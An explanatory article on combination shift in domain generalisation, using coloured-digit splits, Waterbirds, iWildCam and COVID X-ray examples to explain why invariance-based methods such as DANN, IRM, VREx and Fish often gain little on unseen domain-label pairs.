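# Combination shift in domain generalisation: why invariance-based methods often gain little on unseen domain-label pairs

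## What is combination shift?

Combination shift is a mismatch between a machine learning model's training data and the data it is later used on. Every condition and every category in the later data also occurs in the training data, but some of the pairings are new. For example, a classifier trained on red 7s and blue 0s faces combination shift when it has to classify a blue 7. The problem belongs to domain generalisation, the part of machine learning concerned with models that stay accurate when the conditions behind their inputs change.

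The label is what the model has to predict, and the domain is the condition under which an input arose, such as its colour, drawing style, background or camera. In *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a small test bed in which the label is a digit and the domain is its colour. They took MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and coloured each image red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The five domains and ten labels make a grid of 50 domain-label pairs, and the experimenter decides which pairs go into the training data.

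In one of their splits the model trains on red digits of every kind and on zeros of every colour (● marks a training pair, ○ a test pair):

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| yellow | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| green | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| blue | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
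| purple | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |

Fourteen domain-label pairs are used for training and 36 for testing. A person who had learned the shape of a 7 from red examples would easily read a blue one, but a network trained in the ordinary way got only about 57% of the test digits right.

Ordinary training here means empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which adjusts the model to minimise its average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong predictions) on the training data. This objective doesn't favour either of two rules that fit the data equally well. If the training set held only red 7s and blue 0s, for example, "red means 7" would fit as well as any rule about shape. The split above is less extreme, since red occurs with every digit, but the model can still learn that any colour other than red means 0, which is right for every non-red training image but wrong for every test image.

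### The formal definition

Zhang and colleagues define the shift by which values occur at all, ignoring how often. Write $Y_1^{\text{train}}$ for the set of domains in the training data, $Y_2^{\text{train}}$ for the set of labels, and likewise for the test data. Combination shift requires

$$Y_1^{\text{test}} \subseteq Y_1^{\text{train}} \quad\text{and}\quad Y_2^{\text{test}} \subseteq Y_2^{\text{train}},$$

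while at least one pair in the test data is missing from the training data. In the extreme case the two sets of pairs are disjoint, so that the model never gets an easy question. All five of their coloured-digit splits are of this kind. Besides the one in the grid above, there is a split with three digits for each colour (15 training pairs) and there are three random splits with 25, 35 and 45 training pairs.

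Outside such experiments, a test set usually mixes domain-label pairs seen in training with new ones, so a good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on the new pairs. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any one domain-label pair ("group" is a common name for a pair).

The definition so far does not say what the inputs inside a cell look like. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) call the problem "compositional shift" and add a condition on these inputs. Let $z$ stand for a pair, $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the test distribution. They require $p(x \mid z) = q(x \mid z)$ for every pair that can be formed from the observed domains and labels. A blue 7 in the test must look the way blue 7s would have looked in training, had there been any. Only the frequencies of the pairs may change,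 from $p(z)$ to $q(z)$. Without this condition, a model might fail on blue 7s because somebody with unfamiliar handwriting wrote them, which is a different problem.

Their version also covers more than two factors. With $m$ attributes of $d$ values each, there are $d^m$ combinations, so five attributes with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. Few datasets will include all of them.

A third name is "compositional generalisation", which refers to the ability a model needs rather than to the shift in the data. *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the same grid of domains and labels, with a mask of ones and zeros marking the pairs available for training. The term is also used more widely, including in the neighbouring field of compositional zero-shot learning, where a model has to name both an object and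 its attribute. Under combination shift, the model only has to predict the label. For example, after training on old cats and young tigers, it has to recognise a young cat as a cat but does not have to predict its age.

### How it differs from other shifts

| Shift | What changes between training and test | Coloured-digit example |
|---|---|---|
| Combination shift | Some pairs are new; every domain and label is familiar | Red 7s and blue 0s, then blue 7s |
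| Domain shift | A whole domain is new | Red and blue digits, then orange ones |
| Label shift | The proportions of the labels | Few 7s, then many |
| Spurious correlation with rare pairs | The proportions of the pairs, none of which is new | 7s nearly always red, then 7s equally in all colours |

Domain generalisation research usually studies domain shift, where, in the notation above, the labels stay the same and $Y_1^{\text{train}} \cap Y_1^{\text{test}} = \varnothing$. Zhang and colleagues suspect that generalising under domain shift is too ambitious a goal, and ask whether anyone could understand art after seeing only photographs. Combination shift is easier in that the learner gets some data from every domain, but harder in that the mix of labels can differ greatly between domains. In the grid above, for example, blue contains only zeros.

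Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Combination shift can occur even when the label proportions don't change. Suppose each of five colours is paired with its own two digits in training (red with 0 and 1, yellow with 2 and 3, and so on, with blue getting 6 and 7). The training set has equally many images of each of these ten pairs, and the test set has equally many of each of the other 40. Every digit makes up a tenth of both sets and every colour a fifth, but a 7 is always blue in training and never blue in the test set. Under the condition that Mahajan and colleagues add, combination shift can be seen as label shift over pairs, although some pairs have a proportion of zero in training.

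That zero also separates combination shift from the much-studied case of spurious correlation, where a feature such as the background happens to correlate with the label in the training data. The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, where a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds and the domain is the background, water or land. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, lists 4,795 training images for Waterbirds. The largest of the four bird-background groups has 3,498 images and the smallest has 56. All four groups are present, so a model that relies on the background will at least get some training images wrong.

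As their running example of combination shift, Mahajan and colleagues remove waterbirds on land from the Waterbirds training data. The remaining training groups are waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, so every training image with a land background shows a landbird. The test set still contains all four groups.

Reweighting, a common remedy for spurious correlation, shows why rare and absent are different problems. ERM minimises

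$$R = \sum_z p(z)\,R(z),$$

where $R(z)$ is the average loss on pair $z$. The 56 images of the smallest Waterbirds group make up about 1.2% of this sum, so the model can neglect them at little cost. Multiply the loss on each of them by about 21, scale the other groups in the same way, and each group counts for a quarter. The model now pays for its mistakes on the rare pair. For an absent pair $p(z)$ is zero, and zero times any weight is zero. There are no images to carry the weight, and $R(z)$ can be as bad as it likes without affecting the objective.

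The experimental results match the arithmetic. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With all four Waterbirds groups in training, Mahajan and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% for group DRO and 62.3% for ERM. They then deleted one group at a time and averaged the worst-group accuracy over the four resulting datasets. Group DRO's 25-point advantage disappeared, with its accuracy falling to 42.3% and ERM's to 43.0%.

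Group information can still help at that point. Two methods that correct the model's output scores for unequal group frequencies reached about 75% in the same experiment. Reweighting the remaining groups can also have an indirect effect, since giving more weight to landbirds over water makes the background less predictive of the bird. But no choice of weights supplies evidence about the missing pair itself. The model has to infer the correct label there from other cells, and the pattern of observed cells (whether they form a connected grid) limits how much it can infer.

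The usual division of benchmarks tends to leave out combination shift. *WILDS* (2020), a widely used collection of datasets with real-world shifts, distinguishes domain generalisation, where the test domains are new, from subpopulation shift, where the test domains are familiar but their proportions change. In its formal setting, each domain has one fixed distribution over inputs and labels. If colour is the domain and every blue digit in training is a zero, then every blue digit in the test set must also be a zero, however common blue becomes. A blue 7 in the test set therefore fits neither category unless one redefines the domains.

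### Missing pairs in real data

Real datasets often have empty cells in their grids, as the coloured digits and the doctored bird dataset do. iWildCam, one of the datasets in *WILDS*, consists of 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps, with 182 labels (roughly, 181 kinds of animal plus "empty"). If each camera is a domain, the grid has 58,786 cells, with an average of about three and a half photographs per cell. The photographs are very unevenly spread. About a third show no animal, and the number per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. A camera with one photograph fills only one of its 182 cells. Cells also stay empty because different species visit different cameras. *DataS^3* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for a particular deployment, likewise describes species and backgrounds that vary by location.

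A known species appearing for the first time at a known camera is therefore a natural instance of combination shift. The official iWildCam test measures domain shift instead, because all of its photographs come from 48 cameras that are absent from training. A standard model's macro F1, which weights every species equally, fell from 47.0 on photographs taken by the training cameras on other days to 31.0 on photographs from the new cameras. *WILDS* suggests that the model may tie particular species to particular places, a kind of error that missing pairs make more likely, but new scenery could also explain part of the drop.

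Wang and colleagues argue that the problem in iWildCam is better described as missing domain-label pairs than as new domains. The official version treats two cameras in similar forests as different domains, which hides what they have in common. So they replaced the cameras with six scene types: forest, trail and savanna, each in colour and in greyscale. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, assigned the photographs to these types, so some assignments are probably wrong. The new grid of scene types and labels is still sparse. For testing, they count a pair as unseen if it has 20 or fewer training images, so some "unseen" pairs are rare rather than absent from training.

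The gaps in NICO++ come instead from a minimum image count. For *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues collected images of 80 object categories in ten shared domains, such as grass, water and dim light. They searched the web for phrases like "dog sitting on grass", and two annotators had to agree on each image. The version most relevant here, prepared by Yang and colleagues, has 60 labels and six domains, which gives 360 possible pairs. They removed from training every pair with fewer than 75 images, leaving 337 pairs and 23 gaps. This threshold imitates natural scarcity fairly well, because it removes pairs that already had few images.

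No domain is missing entirely, since that alone would remove 60 pairs. Yang and colleagues still classify the dataset as "attribute generalisation", which they describe as the case where an attribute is wholly absent from training. Their four basic types of shift don't include a separate one for an attribute that appears in training but is missing for certain labels. Their validation set, which researchers use to tune a model's settings, also keeps all 360 pairs. Tuning on it therefore draws on pairs the model is not supposed to have seen, so Mahajan and colleagues deleted the 23 pairs there too.

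Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined how such groups had assembled their training data and rebuilt a typical dataset. Its 408 positive images came from an online repository of figures from publications and other web sources, while its 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. With data source as the domain and diagnosis as the label, the training data fill only two of the grid's four cells, because they include no healthy patients from the repository and no COVID-19 patients from the hospital.

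The networks did very well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. This is a domain shift rather than a combination shift, because neither Spanish source had appeared in training. A smaller experiment comes closer to testing unseen domain-label pairs. X-rays carry small markers that show left and right, and the style of these markers differed between the two training sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative image, which now had the marker typical of positives, and lowered them for the positive image. Neither simpler networks nor stricter labels based on a radiologist's reading improved performance on the outside data.

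Cleaning the images may not be enough to fix this. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that networks still used traces of an image's source to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia, even after the images were cropped to the lungs and several known differences between sources were removed. One possible trace the paper mentions is the signature of an X-ray machine used only for patients in a COVID-19 ward.

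DeGrave and colleagues point out that training the network to discard everything related to the source would also make it discard the diagnosis, because source and diagnosis coincide perfectly in the training data.

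## Why can missing pairs defeat invariance-based methods?

A classifier is invariant in the strict sense if its output stays the same under a given transformation of the input. If the transformation is recolouring, such a classifier would read blue 7s as well as red ones. Training for this directly requires the same image in two colours, or a way to make such pairs. The methods in this section have neither, so they compute a statistic on each domain, here the red images and the blue ones, and penalise the model when the two values differ.

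That substitute works reasonably well when every colour comes with the same mix of digits. When pairs are missing, it can penalise a classifier that ignores colour or fail to penalise one that relies on it.

We can split a model into a feature extractor $\Phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its features), and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a label. $R_e$ is the average loss in domain $e$.

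| Method | What it tries to make equal across domains |
|---|---|
| DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) | The distribution of the features |
| CORAL (correlation alignment) | The covariances of the features |
| Matching within labels | The distribution of the features for each label separately |
| IRM (invariant risk minimisation) | The best classifier on top of the features |
| VREx (variance risk extrapolation) | The average loss |
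| Fish | The direction in which training changes the model |

### Matching features across domains

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) trains two classifiers on the same features, one to predict the label and the other to predict the domain. The domain classifier is trained to lower its own error, while the feature extractor is trained to raise that error and lower the label classifier's. If this works, the features help predict the label but not the domain.

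Ordinary training can pursue the two opposing aims together by using the gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) had introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Neural networks learn by passing gradients (how the loss would change with each parameter) backwards from the output. The reversal layer sits between the features and the domain classifier. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back, so the extractor learns to make the domain harder to guess. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens this effect.

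CORAL computes the covariance matrix of the features in each domain (how much each feature varies, and how the features vary together) and penalises the squared difference between the matrices. This is a weaker constraint than matching the full distributions, because two distributions can differ and still have the same covariances.

Suppose DANN succeeds completely, so that the features have the same distribution in both domains. For example, the red training images might be half 0s and half 1s, and the blue ones half 1s and half 2s. The missing pairs are then blue 0s and red 2s.

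| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/2 | 1/2 | missing |
| blue | missing | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The TV between the two label distributions here is $\frac12(\frac12 + 0 + \frac12) = \frac12$.

The classifier works only from the features, so if these have the same distribution in both colours, the predicted labels do too. Call that distribution $q$, and call the true label distributions $p_{\text{red}}$ and $p_{\text{blue}}$. In each colour, the error rate is at least the total variation distance between the true labels and the predicted ones. (If half the images are 0s and the model answers "0" for only a fifth of them, it must get at least three tenths wrong.) The triangle inequality then gives

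$$\varepsilon_{\text{red}} + \varepsilon_{\text{blue}} \;\ge\; \text{TV}(p_{\text{red}}, q) + \text{TV}(q, p_{\text{blue}}) \;\ge\; \text{TV}(p_{\text{red}}, p_{\text{blue}}) = \tfrac12 .$$

The mean error on the domain-label pairs seen in training is therefore at least 25%. A model can reach this minimum by giving 0s and 2s the same features and predicting "0" for both, which classifies every red image correctly and half the blue ones incorrectly.

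A classifier that used only shape would make no mistakes, but it would violate the matching requirement. Its features for a 0 would occur only among red images and its features for a 2 only among blue ones, so the domain classifier could predict the colour from the digit. To remove all information about colour, the extractor also has to remove some information about the digit, and the chest X-rays were the extreme case of this.

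The coloured-digit grid with 14 training pairs is nearly as bad. Red has all ten digits in roughly equal shares, while blue has only zeros, so the distance between their label distributions is about 0.9. If the model classifies every blue zero correctly, exact matching forces it to predict 0 for every red digit too, and about 90% of those predictions are wrong. If each colour instead has its own two digits, exact matching gives all five colours the same predicted distribution $q$. The accuracy in each colour can't exceed the share of $q$ that falls on that colour's digits, so the five accuracies add up to at most 1 and the mean error is at least 80%.

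In practice DANN balances the domain penalty against the label loss and need not reach an exact match. The argument extends to this case, because no classifier can make two distributions further apart than they already are in the features:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{red}} + \varepsilon_{\text{blue}} \;\ge\; \text{TV}(\text{labels}) - \text{TV}(\text{features}).$$

Shape features leave the two distances equal and the bound at zero. Any closer match raises the minimum error.

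Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound of the same kind using the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, another measure between 0 and 1 of how far apart two distributions are. For two domains $S$ and $T$ it reads

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(\text{labels}_S, \text{labels}_T) - d_{JS}(\text{features}_S, \text{features}_T)\Big)^2 .$$

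The theorem assumes that there are only two labels, that the input determines the label, that both domains share one classifier on top of the features, and that the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. The example above has three digits, so we have to reduce the task to "is this a 0?" before we can compare the two bounds. Half the red images are 0s and none of the blue ones are. With exactly matched features, the summed error is therefore at least 16% by the theorem and at least 50% by the total variation argument.

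Zhao and colleagues studied domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled data from one domain and unlabelled data from another. Their bound holds however the classifier was trained, so it also applies when both domains have labels. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from a similar bound that better alignment worsens joint error when label distributions differ. Strictly, better alignment raises only the lowest possible error, so a poor classifier on badly aligned features can still do worse than a good one on well-aligned features.

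Matching can also fail when the domains have the same mix of labels. Zhao and colleagues give an example with numbers as inputs. In one domain the numbers lie between −1 and 0, and the upper half has label 1. In the other they lie between 1 and 2, and the lower half has label 1. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is right everywhere. Adding 1 to the first domain and subtracting 1 from the second makes the two match perfectly but reverses their labels relative to each other. Any rule is then wrong in exactly one domain at every point, so its two error rates always sum to 1, although Zhao and colleagues point out that the theorem gives a minimum of zero. A misalignment like this would show up in the training loss if both domains had labels, but not if it affected a domain-label pair with no training images.

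CORAL can avoid this problem in the three-digit example. If the extractor places 0, 1 and 2 at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, the variance is ¼ in both colours and the classifier makes no mistakes. Some implementations also match the average features, which brings the problem back. The red and blue averages can be equal only if 0s and 2s have the same average feature.

### Matching features within each label

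An obvious repair is to compare red 1s only with blue 1s. The requirement becomes

$$P_{\text{red}}(\Phi(X) \mid Y = y) = P_{\text{blue}}(\Phi(X) \mid Y = y)$$

for each label $y$ that occurs in both colours. A classifier that reads shape now meets it however much the mix of digits differs.

This fix has a drawback, because a label seen in only one domain has no examples from another domain to match. In the three-digit example, only the 1s can be compared across domains. In the grid with 14 training pairs, only the zeros can, so the extractor may represent red 7s in any way that helps classify them.

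One possible rule labels anything shaped like a 1 as "1", and any other digit as "0" if the image is red or "2" if it is blue. This rule is right on every training image. If the extractor outputs the rule's label as its feature, red 1s and blue 1s have identical features and the requirement holds exactly. But the rule labels every blue 0 as "2" and every red 2 as "0", so it is wrong on both missing pairs. This "colour rule" is also useful for testing the other methods.

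### One best classifier, equal losses and aligned gradients

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, gave up on matching the features themselves. They look for features on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e .$$

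Their coloured-digit test shows what this constraint can detect. The label indicates whether a digit is in the range 0–4 or 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour (red or green) matches the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Each domain here contains images in both colours, unlike the domains in the grid of 5 colours by 10 digits.

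ERM prefers colour because it is the better predictor in training. IRM's constraint rules colour out, because colour alone justifies 80% confidence in the label in the first domain and 90% in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is optimal in both. Shape alone justifies 75% confidence in both domains. In this test IRM did far better than ERM on the reversed domain. Matching features within each label could also have worked here, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, but it would fail if, for example, one domain had more 5s and another more 9s within the same class.

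The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem in every domain. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty on a gradient:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. If scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in some domain, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty is positive. A colour-based model that is 85% confident everywhere is overconfident in the 80% domain and underconfident in the 90% domain, so both domains add to its penalty.

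VREx compares the losses directly. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the domain losses to their sum:

$$\sum_{e} R_e + \beta\, \text{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m).$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ recovers ERM. In the same coloured-digit test, a model that predicts from colour misclassifies 20% of images in one training domain and 10% in the other, while a model that predicts from shape misclassifies 25% in both. A large $\beta$ favours the shape model, even though its loss is higher in both domains.

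Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't distinguish a poor fit from a domain that is simply harder. Missing pairs can make one domain harder than another. In the 14-pair grid, the red images span ten digits, while the blue ones are all zeros. An imperfect shape-based classifier will probably have a higher loss on red, and it can reduce the variance in loss by doing worse on blue zeros.

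Fish works on the gradients. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes its objective as the training loss plus a term that rewards a large inner product between the gradients of different domains. With $G_e$ for the gradient of the loss in domain $e$, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the red images changes the blue loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, G_{\text{red}} \cdot G_{\text{blue}} .$$

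A positive inner product between the red and blue gradients means that learning from red also improves the model on blue. Shape features should help in both colours, while shortcuts that depend on colour should not. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), which introduced Fish, reports that Fish's gradients were better aligned than ERM's by the end of training.

Related methods measure gradient agreement in other ways. IGA penalises the variance between the domains' gradients, Fishr compares how much the gradients of individual examples vary within each domain, and AND-mask drops gradient components whose sign most other domains don't share. According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, matched gradients should encourage the model to rely on causes that hold in every domain. That reasoning doesn't cover labels missing from a domain. During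 training, even a model that relies on shape should get different gradients from red images of all ten digits and blue images of only zeros.

### Why a perfect fit can satisfy the constraints

The coloured digits in the grid have no flipped labels, so a large enough network can fit the training data perfectly. A perfect fit removes the signal that IRM and VREx use.

In the three-digit example, the colour rule and the correct rule agree on every training image, so any quantity computed from the model's answers on those images is the same for both. Each rule has zero loss in red and zero loss in blue, so the variance in VREx is zero. If the features are just the model's answers, DANN penalises both rules equally, and within-label matching can't separate them either.

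IRM's penalty also vanishes when the model fits the training data perfectly. With squared loss, the gradient in each domain is the average of $(\Phi(X) - Y)\,\Phi(X)$, which is zero when every prediction equals its label. With the logistic loss, common in classification, the gradient only approaches zero. For an image that the model classifies correctly with margin $m$ (a measure of its confidence), it is $-m/(1+e^m)$. At $m = 10$ this is about −0.0005, and squaring it makes the penalty negligible. The logistic loss has no exact minimum here, because more confidence always lowers it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires a classifier that comes arbitrarily close to the best loss in every domain, and a perfect fit meets that requirement too.

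IRM's original constraint can also be empty without a perfect fit. For the usual losses, it requires that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h]$$

be the same in any two domains for every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. When each domain is a colour and the features retain the colour, no value occurs in both red and blue. There is nothing to compare, and even the raw image passes as an invariant feature. The original IRM test avoided this because both of its training domains contained both colours. Kamath and colleagues prove the equivalence, and its application to missing pairs follows directly from the definition.

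Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated much of this in the dialogue between two students that closes their paper. One student says that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of inputs covered by the training domains combined. Blue 7s lie outside that range. The students also agree that if some available model has zero error in every domain, it makes sense to use ERM to look for zero training error, although this may take data from many domains.

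Krueger and colleagues similarly conclude that IRM shouldn't be expected to beat ERM if the domains differ only in which inputs occur and a given input has the same label in every domain, because every predictor then counts as invariant. Coloured digits meet these conditions, since a picture of a blue 7 is a 7 in any domain.

They argue that VREx can still help in such cases, because equalising losses means training gives more weight to the domains where the model does badly. This only works if some losses still differ. Their proofs that VREx finds the true causes of the label also need more data than a grid with gaps provides. The linear result requires three distinct interventions on every input variable (an intervention sets the variable to a chosen value), and the general result requires equal losses under all possible interventions on the input. Turning a red 7 blue would be one such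 intervention, so the general result assumes access to images that are missing from the grid.

The argument is weaker for Fish. When the training loss reaches its minimum, the gradients and their inner products are zero, whichever rule the model has learned. But Fish rewards large inner products, so it may keep the model from fitting the training data perfectly. Two networks that make the same predictions can also have different gradients during training. Fish could therefore favour the correct rule over the colour rule, or the reverse, but no term in its objective measures the model's prediction on a blue 0.

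### Theoretical critiques of IRM

IRM can fail even when no pair is missing. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with two labels whose input mixes invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every domain, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies across domains. The paper assumes unlimited data from each domain, so small samples do not cause the failures.

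Suppose the input is a linear mix of these features, with $d_e$ environmental dimensions and $E$ training domains. IRM's best solution then uses only the invariant features, as desired, if and only if $E > d_e$. A combination of environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint only if its best weight is the same in every domain. That gives one equation per domain, and the combination has $d_e$ coefficients that can be adjusted to solve them. When $E \le d_e$, a solution exists, and it also lowers the training loss because it carries extra information about the label. Five domains could rule out at most four environmental dimensions, and backgrounds or cameras probably vary in many more.

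In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training domains and all the features elsewhere. Almost all the training data lie near the training domains, so IRM's penalty on this predictor shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows. The predictor behaves like ERM on nearly every input from a test domain far from all the training domains, and it can be wrong almost every time if the environmental features there indicate the wrong label. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to penalties on the variance of losses, including VREx.

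Like the colour rule, the construction works well where there are training data and badly where there are none. But the theorem assumes the same proportions of the two labels in every domain, which is not generally true when pairs are missing, so it supports the argument about missing pairs only by analogy. The theorem also shows that a bad predictor with a nearly perfect score exists, but does not show whether training would find it.

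Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, in the step from IRM to IRMv1. The original constraint demands the best of all classifiers on top of the features, whereas IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output would help. They reduced the coloured-digit test to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In one of their examples, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time everywhere, while colour disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% in the test domain. IRMv1 with an infinitely strong penalty then does worse on the test domain than ERM (the table gives half the mean squared error):

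| Predictor | Training domain, 20% | Training domain, 25% | Test domain, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, infinite penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always answering 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding more training domains of the same kind doesn't help. The rescaling condition gives one equation per domain, and in this family of domains any two equations imply the rest. The shape-based predictor satisfies these equations, but so do two predictors that use colour. One of those two has the lowest training loss as long as colour disagrees with the label less than about 28% of the time in every training domain.

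ERM and both versions of IRM choose the same label for every input here and differ only in their confidence, so the damage is smaller than it looks from the table. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of the coloured digits, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. All four combinations of shape and colour occur in both training domains, so this flaw is separate from the problem of missing pairs.

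They also report that even the original IRM can choose badly when several predictors are invariant, because the one with the lowest training loss may not be the best in other domains. The constraint is also fragile, since changing the probabilities in a three-domain example by 0.005 or less, as random sampling might, left only the useless predictor that always outputs 0. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty was less sensitive.

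Researchers have mostly responded to these critiques by conceding the gaps and trying to repair them. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved their main guarantee only for linear models and said that they couldn't extend it to the non-linear case. They had also asked whether the linear penalty might fail to exclude predictors that aren't invariant. Kamath and colleagues showed that it does, and Léon Bottou, who co-wrote the IRM paper, contributed part of their analysis. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) addresses the restriction to linear models by developing a causal approach for non-linear ones.

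*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a different invariance condition, MRI, and its results suggest that IRM fails partly because of how it is optimised. On one version of the coloured digits, IRMv1 had a test loss of 0.69, the same as a model that always gives both classes equal probability. Enforcing the same constraint another way reduced this to 0.47, and MRI reached 0.29. But better enforcement of IRM can't help where the domains share no feature values, because the constraint is then satisfied automatically.

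### From what the objectives allow to what training finds

The total variation argument and the bound of Zhao and colleagues are proven. So is the fact that the colour rule and the correct rule score the same on any penalty computed from their training answers. But it is an inference that these results explain the often marginal gains Zhang and colleagues report for invariance-based methods under combination shift.

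Networks don't necessarily adopt the worst rule the data allow. On the 14-pair grid, the rule that any colour other than red means 0 would have scored 0% on the test, whereas ordinary training scored about 57%, so something in the network or the training procedure already favours shape to some extent. A penalty could strengthen or weaken this tendency early in training, while the losses still differ, even if it has no effect at the end.

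Some evidence suggests that penalties matter during training. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between digit collections with different label mixes. Accuracy on the target collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. This is consistent with closer matching eventually doing harm, although overfitting to the source could produce a similar curve. Krueger and colleagues found that VREx sometimes beat chance on coloured digits with very uneven class proportions, while IRM never did. A quarter of the labels in the original version of that task are wrong, so a model that follows shape can't reach zero loss and there are still differences for the penalty to reduce.

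A more direct test would be to train a network with ERM on a grid with missing domain-label pairs and measure its IRM and VREx penalties. If both are already close to zero while the network still misclassifies blue 7s, the constraints add nothing to ERM in practice as well as in theory. If the penalties are large, something else must explain the small gains, perhaps the optimisation.

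## How much do invariance-based methods gain in experiments?

Doubts about these methods began with experiments on domain shift. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz tested a range of domain generalisation methods and found none that did significantly better than carefully tuned ERM. That result is now mainly of historical interest, since Wiles, Gowal and colleagues did find gains over ERM in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), although most came from pretraining and augmentation. The 2020 result also concerned entirely new domains, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks for that task spread domains and labels almost evenly over the training data. It is therefore only indirect evidence about what happens when domain-label pairs are missing.

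### Coloured digits with unseen test pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested four invariance-based methods on the coloured digits, using only unseen pairs. They gave each of MNIST's 60,000 training images one of the five colours with equal probability, then trained a convolutional network for 10,000 steps on the chosen pairs. AXIS is the split with all red digits and all zeros, STEP has three digits for each colour, and the three RAND splits are random. The table shows mean test accuracy in per cent over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

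| | AXIS | STEP | RAND-0.5 | RAND-0.7 | RAND-0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training / test pairs | 14 / 36 | 15 / 35 | 25 / 25 | 35 / 15 | 45 / 5 |
| ERM | 56.7 (12.4) | 47.1 (8.3) | 91.1 (3.7) | 97.2 (1.0) | 98.6 (0.3) |
| IRM | 55.4 (7.2) | 39.5 (7.8) | 87.6 (5.4) | 96.9 (2.4) | 98.2 (0.6) |
| CORAL | 72.5 (17.3) | 49.7 (10.5) | 83.5 (5.8) | 94.6 (3.6) | 98.2 (0.8) |
| DANN | 82.3 (12.8) | 45.0 (3.8) | 91.8 (2.7) | 98.0 (0.3) | 98.5 (0.2) |
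| Fish | 69.1 (14.5) | 45.2 (3.4) | 79.9 (5.1) | 96.3 (1.3) | 98.1 (0.4) |

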